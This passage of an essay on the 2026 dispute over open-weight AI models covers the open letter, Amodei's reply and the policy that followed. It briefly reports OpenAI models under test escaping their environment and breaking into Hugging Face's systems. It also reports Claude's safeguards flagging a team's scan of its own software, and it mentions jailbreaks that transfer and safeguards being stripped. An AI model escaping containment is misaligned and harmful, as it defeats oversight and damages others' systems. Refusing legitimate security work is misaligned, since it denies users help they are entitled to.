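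Black October doesn't settle the argument. A disclosure shows only that someone found a flaw, and defenders using closed models also find and report flaws. Investigators would have to connect particular attacks to GLM-5.3 to attribute the rise to it, and private copies of the model leave little evidence.

Defenders have also used open models. In July 2026, OpenAI models under test escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. *Open Models, Open Harnesses, Open Security* describes how closed models failed Hugging Face when it tried to defend itself, so it used the open-weight GLM-5.2 instead. The article also reports that Claude's safeguards flagged a request to scan software belonging to the author's own team for weaknesses. Filters on closed models can therefore hinder honest security work, a drawback of strict safeguards that counts of blocked attacks don't measure.

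### The open letter and Amodei's reply

The political dispute intensified in July 2026. Kimi K3, an open-weight model from China's Moonshot AI, came close to the best American models, and some US officials were reportedly considering banning American companies from using Chinese open models. On 24 July a group of companies published Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter that asked the US government not to restrict open weights prematurely. The letter had 25 signatories at first (Fortune, 2026), 235 by 2 August (Willison, *Open letters about AI development*, 2026), and later more than 270, according to Microsoft.

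The letter's signatories concede that nobody can take released weights back and that modified versions are hard to trace, but they also write that openness "may be one of the most important paths to AI safety". They argue that a wide community can examine open models, find their vulnerabilities and develop safeguards, and that defenders need models as capable as the attackers'. They support this argument with an analogy to open-source software and cite no study of AI models. Models are much harder to repair than software, a weakness in the analogy that Zingg and colleagues had already pointed out. The signatories could have cited published work instead, such as the research on the refusal direction.

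Anthropic did not sign. Three days later it published a reply by its chief executive, Dario Amodei, who wrote that the company had never advocated a ban. He called open models without dangerous abilities "a public good" and said that banning American companies from using Chinese models would do nothing to stop criminals. He proposed mandatory safety testing before release for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, but would exempt weaker ones such as those from universities and start-ups. He also wants tighter controls on chip sales to China and on distillation, the use of one model's outputs to train another.

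On safety, Amodei disputes two claims, that open models necessarily make safeguards easier to develop and that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He thinks the opposite is at least as likely. The letter is more cautious than this suggests, saying only that openness "may" help. His main example is biology, where a capable model might help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while a vaccine takes years. This is a serious objection to the claim about defenders, but it has little to do with whether open weights help researchers develop safeguards. Amodei offers no more evidence on that question than the letter does. He mentions recent work by Anthropic and the company AE Studio on training models in separable modules, which he considers a promising way to make open models safer.

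Amodei's exemption matters for safety research because much of the published work used models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. Researchers could still repeat most of that work under a rule aimed only at the most capable systems. But they could lose access to large open models such as Kimi K3.1 Pro and DeepSeek-V4-Pro if these failed the test. That would be a loss because results from small models don't always hold for larger ones.

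Two government-backed sources are more measured. NTIA's 2024 report, which relied heavily on public comments and existing research, listed wider participation in AI research among the benefits of open weights. The International AI Safety Report 2026, written by a large group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, describes open models as valuable for research, especially for people with few resources. It also warns that attackers can study an open model to find flaws in similar closed ones.

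The International AI Safety Report bases that warning on a review of others' work, and experiments on transfer partly support it. For example, the conversations that Rodríguez Béjar and colleagues developed on gpt-oss-120b usually worked on GPT-5 but seldom on Claude. The report treats this transfer as a danger, but it also makes open models useful to red teams testing closed ones. Whether the danger or the benefit is greater depends on whether the closed model's developer hears about the flaw and fixes it before somebody exploits it.

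In its July estimate, the UK AI Security Institute says that some safety research needs access to weights, including some of the work of its own Model Transparency team. The institute doesn't sell models, so it has less at stake than most of the people in the dispute.

### Who would gain from restrictions

Anthropic sells access to closed models, and cheap open ones compete with them. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) put the company's valuation at $965 billion in May 2026 and reported that it was preparing to go public. Critics including David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, say that scrutiny of open models could become regulatory capture, in which safety rules protect the largest companies from competition. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reports this charge and states that closed developers do stand to gain. Lawfare repeats an unnamed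 source's claim that leading AI laboratories or their allies lobby for a ban every three to five months. One anonymous source is weak evidence, and Amodei denies that Anthropic has ever lobbied for one.

Many of the letter's signatories have commercial interests too. Nvidia sells the chips that open models run on and has since moved to buy Hugging Face. Microsoft and Amazon rent out computing power, and Together AI and Fireworks AI charge customers to run open models for them. The security company CrowdStrike also signed, although its chief executive later told Stokel-Walker that abliterated models were "certainly problematic".

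OpenAI has been on both sides of the dispute. On 22 July, Axios described it as sharing Anthropic's position, but it signed the letter soon afterwards. Then, three days after Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned about open models with cyber skills close to the best available, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. OpenAI sells closed models and has also released gpt-oss, so it has a commercial interest in either outcome.

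These interests are a reason to prefer evidence that others can check. Outsiders can rerun Anthropic's tests of GLM-5.3 because the weights are public, but they have no frozen copy of Claude on which to check Anthropic's claim that the attacks failed against it.

### Policy in December 2026

The ban that the letter's signatories feared had not been imposed by December 2026. In August, the Trump administration introduced a voluntary framework under which leading developers have new models checked for safety before release, but 商傳媒 reports that it doesn't cover open-weight models. As of early September, no federal policy required developers to build particular safeguards into their models or stopped a company from selling a model with its safeguards removed. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, objected that American companies were making money from dangerous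 abilities without oversight.

The European Union's AI Act exempts open models from some documentation duties unless they are powerful enough to pose what the law calls systemic risk. Developers of models that pose such a risk must evaluate them, including by adversarial testing, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents, whether or not they publish the weights. These duties fall on companies that offer models in the EU and would not restrain a criminal who already has a copy of a model.

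Mandatory testing of the kind Amodei proposes would have the same limitation unless other countries took part. Z.ai and Moonshot AI are Chinese, and a capable model released in one country becomes available everywhere. Amodei acknowledges this and thinks China might cooperate on biological weapons, because it has its own reasons to fear them. He makes no similar prediction about cyberattacks.

Others have given up on controlling access. A commentary in Lawfare calls the attempt to keep dangerous models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle" and urges governments to prepare for a time when anyone can run a model as capable as Mythos on a desktop computer. That means putting more effort into securing government and private systems. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has already told organisations to strengthen their basic security and use AI in their defences. The UK AI Security Institute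 agrees with that advice but still favours combining measures on the models themselves, including training, safeguards, audits and access controls. It admits that no current approach guarantees safety.
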